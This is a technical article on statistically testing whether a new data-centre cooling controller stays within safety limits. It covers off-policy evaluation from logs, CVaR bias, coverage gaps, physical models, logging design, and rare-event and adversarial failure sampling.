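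The usual CVaR estimate is also too low on average, which makes a gate more likely to pass a controller it should reject. The estimate uses the threshold that minimises the sum for the sample, so it can't exceed the sum's value at the true VaR, which on average equals the true CVaR. *A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE* reports that this bias can be significant in small samples, and proves that no unbiased estimator exists without assuming a particular form for the distribution.

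With 100 days and α = 1%, for example, the CVaR estimate is the cost on the worst day. For the normal cost, it averages 125.1 when the true CVaR is 126.7. For the Pareto loss, it averages 6.3 when the true value is 7.0, and it falls below the true value in 74% of samples. An operator who compared this estimate with a limit would usually underestimate the tail risk.

### Effective sample size and the horizon

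The calculations so far assume that the operator can run the candidate. Weighting days logged under the running policy adds noise of its own. The usual summary is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} ,$$

where the average is over days under the running policy. In the fan example, 20% of days have weight 3 and 80% have weight 0.5, so the average squared weight is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 2. A log of 400 days is then worth about 200 days under the candidate.

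That example has one decision a day, whereas the weight for a real day multiplies 288 ratios. If the average squared ratio is $r$ at every step, whatever happened earlier, then

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = r^{288} .$$

| Average squared ratio per step | Average squared weight per day | Effective days out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0024 | 2 | 200 |
| 1.01 | 17.6 | 23 |
| 1.05 | 1.27 million | 0.0003 |

These ratios correspond to very similar policies. Suppose the running policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. The ratio is 1.01 if the candidate chooses one of them 55% of the time, and 1.05 if the candidate chooses that action 61% of the time. Or suppose both policies draw a temperature setpoint at random around a target, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The ratio is 1.01 if their targets differ by 0.05 °C, and 1.05 if they differ by 0.11 °C.

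If a candidate always takes the same action for the same readings, a logged trajectory gets zero weight when it contains even one action the candidate would not take, as Huang and colleagues (2022) point out. If the running policy agrees with the candidate 99% of the time, it agrees at all 288 steps on only 5.5% of days, which leaves 22 usable days out of 400.

The problem may not be visible in the logged weights. In the setpoint example with a ratio of 1.05, half of the logged days have a weight below 0.001, while a typical day under the candidate would have a weight above 1,000. Only about one logged day in 11,000 has a weight that large, so a 400-day log will probably contain none. Analysts often estimate the effective sample size as $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, using the observed weights. This estimate is never below 1, even when the true figure is 0.0003.

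With weights this uneven, more data may also help less than usual. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues, 2025) studies weighted rewards that may have infinite variance. It assumes only that the $(1+\varepsilon)$th power of their size has a finite average, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Its bound on how far a policy learned from the log falls short of the best one shrinks as $n^{-\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$, where $n$ is the number of logged samples. Halving the bound takes four times as much data at $\varepsilon = 1$, which gives the usual square-root rate, and eight times as much at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

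Only the steps at which the two policies differ add to this noise. If the ratio is 1.05 at 24 steps a day and the policies are identical at the other 264 steps, the average squared weight is 3.2, and 400 days give about as much information as 124 unweighted days. An operator who wants to evaluate updates from logs therefore has a reason to make updates that change few decisions.

### Which weights matter for rare failures

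The effective sample size is a rule of thumb that assumes a day's loss is unrelated to its weight. For rare failures, this assumption can be badly wrong in either direction. Let $Z$ be 1 on a day with a violation and 0 otherwise. The weighted estimate of the violation rate averages $wZ$ over the log. Its variance depends on the average of $w^2Z$ under the running policy. One factor of $w$ converts an average under the running policy into an average under the candidate, so

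$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{running}}[w^2 Z] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{candidate}}[wZ] = p\,\bar w ,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight of the candidate's violation days. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{p\,\bar w - p^2}{n} .$$

If the candidate itself produced the log, every weight is 1 and the variance is the usual $p(1-p)/n$. When failures are rare, the $p^2$ term hardly matters, so the variance is about $\bar w$ times that of fresh runs. The formula doesn't include the weights of uneventful days.

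In the fan example, where only economy days overheat, the candidate's violation rate is 0.6% and every violation has weight 3. A log of 1,000 days then gives an estimate of the violation rate only as precise as 332 fresh days would, even though the log's effective sample size is 500.

Now suppose instead that only normal days overheat, and 1% of them do. The candidate's violation rate is then 0.4%, and each logged violation has weight 0.5. The 1,000 logged days estimate that rate about as precisely as 2,000 fresh ones would. This is because the running policy chooses the normal setting twice as often as the candidate does, so the log contains twice as many of these half-weight violations as the same number of fresh days would.

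The estimates are worst when the candidate's violations come from actions the running policy rarely takes. Suppose the candidate takes a risky action on 1% of days and the running policy takes it on 0.01%, which gives those days a weight of 100. If overheating occurs on half of the risky days and on no others, the candidate's violation rate is 0.5%. About 95% of 1,000-day logs contain no overheated day, so they give an estimate of zero. Nearly all the rest contain one, which gives an estimate of 10%, twenty times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate, but almost none of them is useful. The effective sample size doesn't reveal this problem, because the average squared weight is only 1.98, which makes the log appear to be worth 505 days.

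Precision also depends on the number of failures when the logs are weighted. If $k$ is the expected number of violations in the log and failures are rare, the relative error is at least about $1/\sqrt{k}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The error reaches that minimum only if all violations have the same weight. In the last example, $k$ is 0.05, so no choice of weights could have given a useful estimate.

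### Estimating the upper tail directly

This variance formula applies only to the direct estimate, which adds up the weights of the violation days. Adding up the weights of the other days and subtracting the result from 1 can be far noisier.

In the fan example where economy days overheat, the direct estimate has variance 0.018/$n$ and the subtraction has variance 0.994/$n$. With 1,000 days, their standard errors are 0.42 and 3.2 percentage points. Nearly all the extra noise comes from chance variation in how many uneventful days used the economy setting. The direct estimate ignores those days, so the subtraction needs 55 times as many days to reach the same precision.

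Huang and colleagues (2022) suggest estimating the loss distribution both ways at each loss level and keeping the estimate with the lower measured variance. In their experiments, this combination never did worse than either method alone.

A sharper result comes from Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, who ask how much data a gate needs. Let $u$ be the permitted violation rate, γ the gap between that limit and a safe candidate's true rate, and $W$ the largest weight. For a family of problems in which the running policy rarely takes the actions of interest, they prove that the two approaches need logs of the order of

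$$\frac{W u}{\gamma^2} \quad\text{(full log)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{W(1-u)}{\gamma^2} \quad\text{(within-limit records only)},$$

apart from a factor for the confidence level and the number of candidates. If γ is a fixed fraction of $u$, say half, the first grows as $1/u$ and the second as $1/u^2$. At a 1% limit, the second is about 99 times as large.

Better statistics can't remove this gap, because the within-limit records have lost information. In the fan example, these records contain 3 for a good economy day, 0.5 for a good normal day and 0 for an overheated day. The zeros give the number of overheated days but not the setting on each. If the log also keeps the sum of all the weights, subtracting the weights of the good days leaves the total weight of the overheated ones. Bourigault and Bourigault therefore recommend storing the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares,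 which is enough to recover the direct confidence bound exactly.

They tested this on RouterBench, a set of 36,481 prompts with recorded answers and costs for five language models. The candidates were rules for choosing which model answers each prompt, and the limit was on the share of prompts that cost more than a budget. The log chose models uniformly at random. The number of logged prompts that gave a 90% chance of certifying a candidate was:

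| Permitted share over budget | Direct estimate | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 7,300 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 26,700 |
| 1% | 8,600 | More than 300,000 |

With the same 3,640 logged prompts and a 5% limit, the direct bound certified a rule in every trial, while the subtraction did so in 0.3% of them. The theory and the experiment cover only single decisions, so they don't account for how weights grow over a day of 288 decisions.

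Dividing by the sum of the weights, the common fix for estimates that come out too large, doesn't reliably reduce noise in the tail. Bourigault and Bourigault give an example where the running policy takes a failing action half the time, the candidate almost never takes it, and dividing by the sum roughly quadruples the variance.

### A lower bound that applies to every estimator

A cleverer estimator might seem able to avoid these problems. Huang and colleagues address this in their 2022 paper with a minimax lower bound, which concerns the best possible estimator on the hardest possible problem. If losses lie between 0 and $D$ and the log is large enough, the bound states that every estimator of CVaR has, for some loss distribution, an average error of at least

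$$c\,\frac{D}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}{n}} ,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The same bound for the mean has no α, which suggests that a 1% CVaR is 100 times as hard to estimate as the mean, or 10,000 times as hard in days.

The lower bound's factor of $1/\alpha$ doesn't hold with the same constant $c$ for every α, because one step of the proof uses an inequality that fails when α is below about 15%. For example, with fresh runs, where all weights equal 1, the CVaR variance formula gives a standard error of at most $D/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. At α = 1%, that is $10D/\sqrt n$, whereas the lower bound without its constant would be $100D/\sqrt n$.

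The error does grow as $1/\alpha$ when the large weights fall on the failures. Suppose the risky action has a weight of 100, an overheated day costs $D$, and any other day costs nothing. The 1% CVaR estimate then has a standard error of about 71$D/\sqrt n$. If the hall overheated on 0.5% of days whatever the action, the weights and the violation rate would be the same, but the error would be about 10$D/\sqrt n$. The first case needs about 50 times as many logged days as the second to reach the same standard error, even though $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is 1.98 in both.

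A worst-case bound shows that no estimator can guarantee a smaller error on every plant if the analyst knows only the weights and the range of losses. A particular plant may be easier. For example, an analyst who knows how fast the hall heats up after a chiller stops can exclude many of the distributions the bound covers. The bound also can't serve as a confidence bound in a gate, because it limits how small the error can be, not how large.

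### Choosing where to collect data

Most work on off-policy evaluation takes the log as given. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation (2026)* points out that the choice of logging policy greatly affects the error when data are limited. According to Bourigault and Bourigault, the ideal logging policy for estimating a violation rate over single decisions takes each action with probability proportional to the candidate's probability of taking it, multiplied by the square root of the action's chance of causing a violation.

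Suppose 1% of economy days and 0.01% of normal days overheat. The candidate chooses economy 60% of the time. The ideal logging policy would choose it 94% of the time and reach the same precision in about a third fewer days than the candidate would. On RouterBench, logging of this kind cut the number of prompts needed by a factor of 2.3 to 6.0. In a second study, on mathematical reasoning, the factor was only 1.1 to 1.3.

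On a live plant, running the candidate for 1,000 days would overheat the hall about 6.0 times. The ideal logging policy would reach the same precision in only 676 days, but would overheat it about 6.3 times. Since the relative error is at least about $1/\sqrt k$, no logging policy can reach a given precision with appreciably fewer expected failures than the candidate would cause.

In a simulator, failures do no harm and the operator can start from any state. In their work on tail-influence sampling, Bourigault and colleagues use this freedom to simulate individual steps instead of whole runs. They use a small pilot sample to estimate how much the uncertainty about each state and action affects the final CVaR, then simulate most of the remaining steps where that effect is largest. On a cliff-walking task, this cut the mean squared error by 76% compared with complete runs that used the same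 number of simulated steps.

The pilot can miss a rare but serious outcome, in which case the method neglects the state that matters most. A safer version averages the targeted allocation with one based on how often the policy visits each state. Its large-sample error variance is at most twice the best possible, but it can still neglect a state that the pilot wrongly shows as both harmless and rarely visited.

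## Whether logs from a safe controller can show how a new one fails

A longer log from the running policy can't show the effects of an action that the policy never takes, though it would probably include a dangerous state that a small sample missed by chance. Suppose the running policy always uses the normal fan setting and has logged 1,000 days without a violation, while the candidate would use the economy setting on a random 2% of days. The log would be the same whether the economy setting never overheats the hall or always does. In the first case, the candidate is as safe as the running policy, and in the second, its violation rate is at least 2%.

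Statisticians say that such a rate is not identified, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would leave several values possible. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) treats missing coverage as a problem of this type. By the rule of three, 1,000 days without a violation put the normal setting's violation rate at no more than 0.3%, so the candidate's rate is at most 0.98 × 0.3% + 2%, or about 2.3%. After 10,000 such days the bound is 2.03%, and it never falls below 2% because those 2 percentage points come from missing coverage, which more data of this kind can't fix.

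The weighted estimate gives almost no warning of this. Every logged day has a weight of 0.98 and none has a violation, so the estimated rate is zero. Because the weights are all equal, the effective sample size is the full 1,000 days. The only clue is that the weights average 0.98 instead of the 1 expected with full coverage. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes that clue, and with 288 decisions a day the weights would vary far too much to notice a 2% shortfall. Subtracting the weight of the good days from 1 was very noisy in the earlier examples, but it works better here. It gives 2% because it counts everything missing from the log as a violation. A doubly robust estimate would rely on its model's prediction for economy, with no logged economy days to correct it.

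A log can omit some actions and still give an unbiased estimate, as long as those actions contribute nothing to the quantity being estimated. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) uses this fact. For a violation rate, the log can omit actions that can't lead to a violation, but the operator has to identify them from some source other than the log.

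### Logs from a rule-based controller

Coverage is worst when the running policy always takes the same action in the same conditions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) explains that existing estimators fail in this case because they rely on randomness in the log. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) describes the same problem in online advertising auctions, where the highest bidder always wins and companies often can't afford to randomise. Data centres usually have this problem too. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that logs from routine rule-based control cover few combinations of conditions and actions.

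In the Trane project, the old controller was a fixed rule, and many of its actions were the same throughout the log, which covered less than a year. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator to generate the missing data. As a result, models trained on the log often predicted from the sensor readings alone, without using the actions, yet their prediction error was low.

For example, suppose changing a fan setting shifts the temperature by 2 °C, but only 1% of the logged readings were taken at the new setting. A model that accounts for the setting has a typical error of 0.50 °C, and one that ignores it has an error of 0.54 °C. If the setting never changes in the log, the two models have the same error. An analyst who tested a candidate controller with the model that ignores the setting would predict the same temperatures whatever fan setting the candidate chose.

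Luo and colleagues had a lot of data from the rule-based controller, but their models failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, even after the team restricted the models' inputs. They solved this by training only on data from the learned controller, which had tried a wider range of actions, and discarding about ten times as much data from the rule-based one. They suspected that the rule's actions were too closely tied to conditions. For example, if a rule runs a second pump only at high load, a model can't easily separate the pump's effect from the load's.

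Logs from a rule-based controller still allow some useful comparisons near the rule's thresholds. If the rule starts the second pump at a load of 500 tons, the log contains nearly identical conditions with one pump running at 499 tons and two at 501. Comparing them shows the effect of the second pump at about 500 tons, but not what would happen with one pump at 800 tons.

New data arrive slowly, at about 300 samples a day at the Trane sites, and the plant changes in the meantime. Chillers lose capacity and efficiency over months or years as dirt and mineral scale build up, then recover when someone cleans them. Sensors drift, then jump when someone recalibrates them. During the trial, engineers also made several changes to the software that passed the controller's commands to the equipment. An action that was safe with a clean chiller may not be safe with a dirty one, so old records may no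 longer cover the current plant. But discarding them loosens the limit that the data can put on the violation rate. A year without violations limits the rate to about 0.8% of days, while the last 90 days alone limit it only to 3.3% and may not include a summer.

### Evidence that safeguards remove

A safeguard that works well stops the log from recording what would have happened without it. Suppose a fallback controller takes over whenever the hall reaches 24.5 °C. It does so on 40 of 1,000 days, and the hall never exceeds the 25 °C limit. Without the fallback, the policy might have exceeded the limit on all 40 days or on none, so the log is consistent with a violation rate anywhere from 0% to 4% of days.

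This doesn't matter if the gate tests the running policy with the same fallback, because that combination had no violations. It matters if the fallback can fail, or if the candidate approaches the limit faster than the running policy did. Suppose the fallback needs ten minutes to stop a rise in temperature. If the hall is warming by 0.1 °C every five minutes when the fallback takes over, it peaks at about 24.7 °C, but at 0.4 °C every five minutes it reaches 25.3 °C. A log with only slow rises would make the fallback look more reliable than it would be with the candidate.

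Safeguards that change actions, as the building management system could at the Trane sites, can also make the log misleading. Suppose a policy proposes economy on 50 hot days and the building system switches to normal each time. If the log keeps only the proposals, it will seem to contain 50 safe economy days, even though the equipment ran in normal on all of them. The operator should record the proposed action, the action the equipment carried out, and the reason for any change.

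The filter at those sites caused a subtler gap in the log, because it let through only actions that the model then in use predicted to be safe. A retrained model may allow some of the actions that its predecessor blocked. Those actions are missing from the log, and they are probably riskier than the average logged action because at least one model predicted that they were dangerous.

### Worst-case bounds

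An operator can still calculate how bad the missing actions could be. Khan and colleagues divide the quantity of interest into a part that the log covers, which they estimate in the usual way, and a part that it doesn't, which they bound using the smallest and largest possible outcomes. For a violation rate, let $q$ be the probability that the candidate takes an uncovered action during a day, and let $p_c$ be the probability of a violation on a day without one. More exactly, $p_c$ counts only days that have a violation and no uncovered action. Then

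$$p_c \le p \le p_c + q .$$

The same method works for costs, and it shows that a small gap in coverage widens the range for CVaR much more than for the mean. Suppose a normal day costs 100 and an economy day, which the logs don't cover, could cost anything from 90 to 5,000. With economy on 2% of days, the candidate's mean cost is between 99.8 and 198. Its 5% CVaR is between 100 and 2,060, because economy days could make up two fifths of the tail.

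Khan and colleagues study single decisions, but a controller that makes 288 decisions a day has many chances to take an action the logs don't cover. If the candidate has a 0.1% chance of taking one at each step, it takes at least one on 25% of days, so the upper bound on its violation rate is at least 25%. This part of the bound would stay at 0.5% of days only if the candidate took an uncovered action no more than about once in 57,000 decisions.

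In the fan example, the range runs from 0% to 2.3%. With a limit of 3%, the operator could promote the candidate even in the worst case. With a limit of 1%, the log doesn't show whether the candidate would stay within the limit, so the right verdict is "UNRESOLVED", which Lu and Yi's algorithm returns. A gate that relied only on worst-case bounds would probably return this verdict for most updates, because an update usually saves energy by taking different actions.

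Another response is to change the policy under test. *DOLCE* (2025) describes methods that replace the policy of interest with one the log supports, and warns that this answers a different question. That is less of a problem for an operator, who can deploy the restricted version, than for a researcher who wants to know about the original policy. If a runtime filter blocks economy, the candidate's upper bound falls from 2.3% to 0.3%. But if the log comes from a fixed rule, blocking every action the log doesn't cover turns the candidate back into that rule.

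Khan and colleagues get tighter bounds by assuming that outcomes change gradually with conditions. Let $\mu(x)$ be the chance of a violation under some action in conditions $x$, and suppose it can't change by more than $L$ per unit of distance $d$ between conditions. If the log covers that action in conditions $x_1, x_2, \dots$, with estimates $\hat\mu(x_i)$, then apart from sampling error

$$\mu(x) \le \min_i \big\{\hat\mu(x_i) + L\,d(x,x_i)\big\} .$$

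Suppose the running policy uses economy only up to 15 °C outdoors, and the candidate would use it up to 20 °C. At 15 °C, economy overheats the hall on 0.1% of days. The risk at 20 °C is then at most 1.1% if it rises by no more than 0.2 percentage points per degree, or at most 2.6% if it can rise by 0.5 points per degree. In two tests on partly synthetic data, Khan and colleagues obtained bounds that were valid and tighter than the worst case.

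The method makes the assumption explicit, and the operator can repeat the calculation for several values of $L$. But they can't tell from the log which value is right beyond 15 °C. Cooling plants are a difficult case because the risk may be close to zero until the chillers reach their maximum capacity, then rise to nearly 100% within a few degrees.

### What a physical model adds

Physics gives a better reason to extrapolate. By conservation of energy, the hall's temperature $T$ changes at the rate

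$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{P-Q}{C},$$

where $P$ is the heat from the servers, $Q$ is the heat the cooling system removes, and $C$ is the heat capacity of the air, racks and anything else that warms up with the hall. Suppose an ordinary log shows that when cooling falls 10 kW short for ten minutes, the hall warms by 0.12 °C. Then $C$ is 50,000 kJ per degree. If all cooling stops while the servers produce 500 kW, the hall warms by 0.6 °C a minute and goes from 23.5 °C to 25 °C in two and a half minutes. The log has no chiller failure in it, but it contains the one number needed to predict what a failure would do.

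This is a strong argument for using models. Rare events obey the same laws as ordinary ones, so small everyday changes carry information about large and dangerous ones. The equation also makes a model's predictions depend on the controller's actions, because less cooling has to make the hall warmer. This helped Wang and colleagues, who could fit their filter's thermal model to data from safe operation alone. The DCVerse paper argues on theoretical grounds that physical laws rule out many possible models, so choosing among the rest takes less data.

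Zhan and colleagues used a less direct constraint because their logs from conventional controllers had narrow coverage. One part of their model predicts the change from the current state to the next, and another predicts the change back. Training penalises any mismatch between the two predictions, on the principle that the underlying laws of physics are the same when time runs backwards. The controller they built on this model ran without a violation. This supports their approach in ordinary operation, but the constraint gives the model no information about where a cooling unit reaches its maximum capacity.

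A model fitted to normal operation is least tested near the limits. Suppose the log covers fan speeds from 40% to 70%, and the model assumes that cooling increases in proportion to fan speed, which gives 500 kW at full speed. The unit can remove only 430 kW. At a server load of 480 kW, the model predicts that the hall will stay cool, but the hall warms from 23.5 °C to 25 °C in 25 minutes. The model still conserves energy, but its assumed cooling capacity is wrong, and data from fan speeds below 70% may never reveal the error. The energy balance also gives no information about how often chillers fail.

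In the DCVerse project, Zhang and colleagues built a digital twin, a simulation calibrated to one particular plant, to train and test controllers for a real data centre. The twin's average error was between 0.5% and 2.9% across six quantities, such as chiller power and the temperature of returning water. In the twin, the best controller saved 4.09% of energy and always kept the air entering the servers between 18 °C and 27 °C. But the six quantities don't include the temperature or humidity of that air, which the limits apply to. Zhang and colleagues also tested the controllers in the same twin they had trained them in, so the test would not have revealed whether a controller had learned to exploit an error in the twin.

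Their theoretical bound is also hard to use in a gate. Let $e$ be the model's largest error in predicting the next state, over every possible state and action, and let $R$ be the largest reward per step. The part of the bound that comes from model error is

$$\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,e ,$$

where γ is the discount on future rewards. With γ = 0.99, this is 19,800$Re$, while the total discounted reward can be at most 100$R$. To keep the error term below 1% of that total, $e$ would have to be below about one in 20,000. Nobody can check this from a log that lacks some of the states and actions.

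The bound comes from MOReL, a method that combines a model with worst-case reasoning. Whenever a simulated run reaches a state and action for which the model is too uncertain, the run stops and receives a fixed penalty. A gate could do the same by using the physical model close to the logged conditions and assuming the full loss elsewhere. The operator can then use small physical tests to widen the range of conditions in which the model is trusted. In the fan example, running one cooling unit at full speed on a cold night would show how much heat it can remove, without much risk to the servers.

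### Designing a better log

The simplest way to improve coverage is to let the running policy vary its actions at random and to record the probability of each choice. In the first example, suppose the operator uses economy on ten randomly chosen days out of 1,000, and no day has a violation. If the operator divides the 5% error probability equally between the two settings, the upper bounds are 31% for economy and 0.37% for normal. The candidate's upper bound is then 0.02 × 31% + 0.98 × 0.37%, or about 0.98%, which is just under the 1% limit and down from 2.3% without the ten days of economy. If economy is dangerous, the operator can stop the trial after the first violation. The days are chosen at random because staff might otherwise pick only cool ones.

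Spreading the variation over too many actions makes it much less useful. At the Trane sites, the learned controller explored on 5% of steps, choosing at random among actions that had passed its filter and favouring those with promising but uncertain predictions. This gave the models the varied data they needed. But if that 5% were spread evenly over 50,000 actions, each would have a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen at a given step. A candidate that always took one of those actions would have a weight of a million, so the log would cover it only in theory. With two alternatives instead of 50,000, the weight would be 40.

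*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* reports a simulation with 10,000 possible actions in which 1,000 observations of the ten that looked best gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 observations spread evenly over all of them. The candidate also chose among the ten best actions. The paper proves that an even spread is the best protection against the worst case if the designer of the log knows nothing about the future candidate or the outcomes. An operator could therefore save data by deciding, before collecting the log, which settings the next update may use.

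Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, collected varied data quickly on a live server floor. Their controller needed only a few hours of exploration, with no historical data or physical model. According to *Data center cooling using model predictive control*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture slides, each control moved at random within a preset safe range during exploration, with a cap on how far it could move in each 30-second step. Three hours of exploration give 360 steps, more than the number of five-minute readings in a full day. Outside the safe range, predictions depend on the controller's linear model, which the slides describe as an approximation.

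Chen and colleagues choose the probabilities more carefully. They look for a data-collecting policy μ that estimates the performance of a candidate π with as little variance as possible, subject to

$$J^c(\mu) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,J^c(\pi),$$

where $J^c$ is a policy's expected total safety cost and ε is the extra cost the operator will accept. The method first uses an existing log to estimate the candidate's future rewards and costs from each state and action. It then works backwards from the last step. In each state, it chooses the action probabilities that minimise the variance of the weighted estimate while keeping the expected remaining cost within the limit. The candidate itself always meets the limit, so a solution always exists. If the method's estimates are correct, the solution gives no more variance than running the candidate would.

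Chen and colleagues tested their method in simulation with ε = 0. In grid worlds with 1,000 and 27,000 states, collecting data with their method incurred 14% and 15% less cost per run than running the candidate. A method that minimised variance without a safety limit was slightly more accurate per run but incurred about 60% more cost than running the candidate. On five robot tasks, their method matched the accuracy of 1,000 runs of the candidate with 25.4% to 57.5% less total cost.

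These are good results for estimating average reward, but the method is less suitable for testing whether an untried candidate is safe. With ε = 0, its limit allows data collection to be as dangerous as running the candidate. The method also has to estimate the cost of each action from the existing log, which brings back the coverage problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the learned policy may be inaccurate if the log is too small. In that case they recommend running the candidate instead, which is reasonable in a simulator but could be dangerous in a plant.

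The savings can also disappear when we are estimating the violation rate. In the earlier example, the ideal logging policy chose the riskier economy setting 94% of the time, compared with the candidate's 60%. If the safety cost is the number of violations and ε = 0, the logging policy can choose economy at most 60% of the time, so the best allowed policy is the candidate itself.

Comparing the data-collecting policy with the running policy gives better protection. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) includes safety in this kind of design and finds ordinary A/B tests and uniform exploration fairly risky by comparison. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) requires the total safety score of all runs so far to stay above a chosen share of what a known default policy would have scored. When the margin above that share runs out, the method returns to the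 default policy until it has built up more. If the share is 99% and the operator scores each trial day as zero, one day in a hundred can be a trial day. The ten economy days would then fit within 1,000 days of operation.

Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that, for some systems, no method can collect the data efficiently within the safety limit, even when given the problem's parameters in advance. The operator of such a system would have to accept more risk during the trial or keep the old controller.

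## The case for searching for failures and extrapolating from near misses

When ordinary operation produces few failures, an operator can cause them on purpose in a simulator or on a small test rig, then work out how often the same conditions would arise in service. The operator can also measure how close ordinary days come to the limit and extrapolate. Both methods are useful because waiting for failures wastes most of the test. A controller that overheats the hall once in ten years gives no sign of it on the other 3,649 days or so. Ordinary simulation has the same problem. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), which studies extreme heat in a simulated climate, found that only two of 16 repetitions of ordinary sampling produced any examples of the rarest event.

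### Making disturbances more frequent

Overheating often starts with a disturbance, such as a heat wave or a pump fault. Rare-event sampling runs the candidate in a simulator where disturbances are more common than in service. To correct for this, it weights each simulated day by the day's probability in service divided by its probability in the simulator. This is importance weighting again, applied to the weather and the equipment instead of the controller's actions.

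Suppose 2% of days fall in a heat wave, a pump fails on 0.5% of days, and the two are independent. The candidate overheats the hall on 40% of days with both a heat wave and a pump failure, and on no others, so its violation rate is 0.02 × 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.004%, or one day in 68 years. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 days has a 67% chance of containing no violation.

Now let the simulator produce heat waves and pump faults on half of all days each. About 2,500 of the 10,000 days have both, and the hall overheats on about 1,000 of them. Each of those days has a weight of

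$$w = \frac{0.02}{0.5}\times\frac{0.005}{0.5} = 0.0004 ,$$

so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.0004 / 10,000 = 0.004%, which is correct. Its standard error is about 3% of the true rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 28 million days for the same precision.

The estimate is accurate only if the probabilities in the weights are. If pumps are ten times as likely to fail in a heat wave, because they work harder, the true rate is 0.04%, or one day in seven years. The operator can correct this without new simulations by changing the weight to 0.004, but first has to know that pump failures depend on heat. Dependence between extremes can be very strong. In the simulated climate of *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, the rarest combination of heat and dryness was about 1,400 times as likely as if the two were independent.

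A more dangerous error is to make the wrong disturbance more frequent. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that an estimate can then be far too low while its measured error looks small. Suppose outdoor temperature follows a normal distribution. The hall overheats when the temperature is at least four standard deviations above average, and also when it is at least three below, because the cooling towers freeze. An operator worried about heat centres the simulated weather on the hot threshold. After 10,000 simulated days, the estimated overheating rate is about 0.003%, with an apparent error of 2%. The true rate is 0.14%, more than 40 times higher, but the simulator would produce a cold enough day only about once in 800 billion days.

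The usual protection is to draw some of the days from ordinary conditions. If half the simulated days have ordinary weather, no weight can exceed 2, and the 10,000 days should include about seven on which the towers freeze. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) samples from a mixture of this kind and derives a bound on the failure probability that holds for a finite number of runs. The mixture can still miss a failure that is rare in ordinary conditions and absent from the operator's list of disturbances.

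### Splitting runs that approach the limit

Splitting needs no list of dangerous disturbances. It starts with ordinary simulated days, picks out the ones that come close to the limit, and restarts the simulator several times from those moments with fresh random disturbances. The violation rate is then a product of easier probabilities:

1. Simulate 1,000 days. Suppose 100 of them reach 24 °C.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from the moments when those days reached 24 °C. Suppose 80 reach 24.5 °C.
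3. Start 1,000 more from the moments when those runs reached 24.5 °C. Suppose 50 reach 25 °C.

The estimate is 10% × 8% × 5% = 0.04% of days. The relative error would be about 20% if all the runs were independent, compared with about 90% for 3,000 ordinary days. In practice the error is larger than 20%, because restarted runs share history. *Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control* (2025) uses a version of this method, called subset simulation, as a baseline for estimating safety probabilities. An operator can also use the restarted runs to estimate CVaR, because they show how far the temperature exceeds the limit.

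Splitting works only if the current reading helps predict what will happen next. A hall that warms slowly through a hot afternoon passes 24 °C well before 25 °C. But if a chiller trips, the hall can go from 23.5 °C to 25 °C in two and a half minutes. A run that has reached 24 °C may be no more likely than any other to have a chiller trip.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, show that a poor score for selecting runs can distort estimates of rare events. They simulated week-long heat waves over France and the US Midwest with a climate model fast enough to give a reference set of 50,000 summers. Selecting runs by their current temperature worked for heat waves up to about the once-a-century level. Beyond that, the estimated intensity stopped rising, which falsely suggested that heat waves have an upper limit. The team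 then used an AI weather model to forecast each run and duplicated the runs with the hottest forecasts. With 400 parallel runs, this matched the reference for events as rare as once in 50,000 years. For the rarest events, it needed about a hundredth of the computation of direct simulation by most measures. For France, the variance reduction peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events.

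Another remedy is to restart earlier. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) restarts the simulation at a chosen time before each extreme event and perturbs it there, so the event has time to develop differently. About 20 simulated years were enough to estimate events that occur once in 100 to 150 years. For a cooling plant, the operator could restart each run an hour before the temperature rose. This requires a simulator, because the operator can't return a real hall to an earlier state.

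### Searching for failures with an adversary

An adversary is a program that looks for conditions in which the controller fails. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) separated this search from estimating the failure rate. Its hardest case was a simulated humanoid robot that had trained for about 300,000 episodes and typically fell in one episode out of 110,000. There were too few falls to learn which starting positions were dangerous, so the team trained a failure predictor on earlier versions of the controller, which fell more often.

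The adversary searched for a failure by drawing many starting positions at random and running the robot from the one with the highest predicted risk. It typically found a fall after 33 episodes, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. In a driving simulator, it found a crash after five episodes, about 198 times faster.

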